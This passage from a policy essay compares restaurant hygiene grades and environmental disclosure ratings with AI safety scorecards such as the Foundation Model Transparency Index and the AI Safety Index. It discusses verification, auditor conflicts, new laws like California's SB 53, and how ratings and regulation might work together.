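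Inspectors might simply have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They estimated that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illnesses by 20%. Their 2003 study became a standard example of successful disclosure, and officials elsewhere cited it when they introduced restaurant grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute that the grades reduced illness. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Using longer records, Ho and colleagues found that a huge salmonella outbreak, caused largely by contaminated eggs, had struck Southern California shortly before the grades arrived. Illness was already falling by then, and it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The table shows reported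 salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

| County | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

From 1997 to 1999, cases fell by 41% in Los Angeles and 46% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the Southern Californian counties outside Los Angeles and found the same "effect" of grading there.

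In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirm that illness did not fall significantly more in Los Angeles than in the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene beyond the county's borders. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether grades in one county could have cut illness by a fifth across the whole region at once. Their doubt is reasonable, because the region stretches as far as San Diego, 120 miles away, and the egg outbreak is a simpler explanation for the region-wide fall, though some chains may have raised their standards everywhere.

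Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or revenue, so the evidence that diners respond to grades still stands, but the evidence that kitchens became safer is much weaker. New York's results are also hard to interpret. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. The increase could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, and Ho had earlier found that New York's inspectors scored very inconsistently.

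A grade also has more effect when it appears where customers will see it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco with the review website Yelp. Posting the city's existing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received the warning were less likely to earn a second one.

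### How the AI scorecards compare

The table applies these conditions to the AI scorecards and adds another, that the rater repeats the same test, because a company that improves needs to see the result in its next score. PROPER met this condition by publishing new colours at regular intervals on a fixed scale.

| Condition | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | Tests of models |
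|---|---|---|---|
| The rater can verify conduct | Weak: it scores what companies publish | Partial: it uses outside tests but cannot check survey answers | Strong, but only for the behaviour tested |
| Companies cannot choose or influence the rater | Partial: some companies avoided a score by declining to take part | Fairly strong: companies get a grade even if they refuse to help | Mixed: Gray Swan sells services to developers it ranks |
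| Readers can understand the result | Fairly strong: one score out of 100, easily mistaken for a safety score | Strong: letter grades | Mixed: one company can come first and last in different tests |
| Somebody acts on the result | Partial: some business customers ask about transparency | Weak: mainly press coverage | Unknown |
| Improvement is affordable | Yes for documents, less so for trade secrets | Yes for policies, no for delaying a model | Probably, where more training can correct the behaviour |
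| The rater repeats the same test | Weak: only nine of 100 indicators stayed unchanged in 2025 | Fairly strong: two editions a year, with 35 of 37 indicators kept in July 2026 | Too new to judge |

Tests of models come closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because they don't rely on what the developer says. But they can't show whether a company would delay a dangerous model or punish an employee who raised concerns. A rater would need access to internal records to check that.

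AI scorecards could also easily borrow from PROPER by giving developers a private grade six months before publication. A developer that sees a draft score only a few weeks ahead can do little except find more documents. Six months would leave time to run a missing safety test or give a safety team more authority. But AI models change quickly, so a grade given in January may describe a model that the company has replaced by July.

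### Who uses the scorecards?

Business customers are the most promising audience for AI scorecards, since some have already asked developers about transparency. The official page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that in 2025, developers selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as other developers for transparency about the data, labour and computing used to build their models. This difference does not show that customers read the index.

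Customers' interests only partly overlap with public safety. A bank may worry about lawsuits or leaks of its clients' information, but it has less reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Restaurant grades avoid this problem because diners who ignore a C risk getting food poisoning themselves.

Investors could put financial pressure on companies with bad grades, as they have on polluters. García López and colleagues cite a 1997 study of 130 American companies by Konar and Cohen, which found that bad publicity from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) lowered share prices, and that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions most. No comparable result has emerged for AI grades, and one may be hard to find. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a poor AI safety grade would probably barely move Alphabet's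 or Meta's share price.

There is also little public evidence that insurers use the grades to set premiums or that researchers use them to choose an employer, though both would have good reasons to. Charging badly rated developers higher premiums would put a price on their risk. AI companies compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, so if those researchers turned down jobs because of a grade, L could become large even if no customers cared about the grade.

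Legislators may have more influence than any of these groups, but they can borrow an index's ideas without looking at any company's score. A developer may then obey the law without caring any more about its grade.

### What new laws change for raters

New laws require developers to provide some of the information that raters have had to ask for. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to send the AI Office a framework and reports on their most advanced models, but the public may not see all of it.

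SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework. This prohibition could help raters more than another published policy would. Grossman's argument about silence assumes that sellers do not lie, and a legal penalty makes that assumption more realistic. But the law as signed does not require an outside audit, so someone would still have to discover any false statements.

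If legislators do require audits, the Gujarat experiment suggests they should consider carefully who chooses the auditor. An AI developer that can choose its own auditor will have the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a textile plant did. A regulator could assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Few people can audit an advanced AI model, however, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to, so random assignment would not remove every conflict of interest.

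The EU's rules for ESG raters offer a model for overseeing AI raters. They require raters to have authorisation, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest, including by separating ratings from services such as consulting, but they let raters choose their own methods. Similar rules for AI would matter most for commercial testers such as Gray Swan. They would make less difference to the Future of Life Institute, which already publishes its method and evidence and would still be unable to see inside the companies. An expensive licence might also drive out small non-profit raters and leave the field to firms that sell other services to developers.

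### Would better laws make scorecards unnecessary?

A regulator can demand documents and impose fines, while a rater can only ask for documents and lower a grade. A regulator can also act much faster. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release. Anthropic has the highest grade in the institute's index, and no grade has ever had such a direct effect on a developer.

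Legal duties also make some indicators pointless, because once every large developer has to publish a framework, a point for publishing one no longer separates careful companies from careless ones. Companies may even comply before a duty takes effect. In Los Angeles, restaurants where displaying grade cards was still voluntary improved their hygiene scores almost as much as those where it was required, and Jin and Leslie suggest that the first group may have expected the rule to reach them soon. AI developers that published frameworks as legal deadlines approached may also have been acting in expectation of the law.

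But required reports are of little use if nobody can interpret them. KLD's ratings seem to have had an effect even though the TRI already published raw figures, and PROPER's designers chose colours because they expected raw data to confuse people. Most readers learn less from a 50-page framework than from a grade, and a law that sets a minimum does not show which companies exceed it. Scorecards can also cover developers that a given law does not reach, including those in China.

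The stronger case is that law and ratings do different jobs, provided raters change what they score. Raters could stop giving credit for documents that the law requires and instead use them to check conduct. For example, if a framework promises a certain test before release, a rater can look for that test in the model's report and mark the company down if it is missing. A false report would then carry a legal risk, which raises q, and a regulator could use the ratings to decide which company to inspect first, which raises L. This would work only if enough of the required information is public. If developers send most of it to regulators in confidence, raters will still be grading what companies choose to publish.
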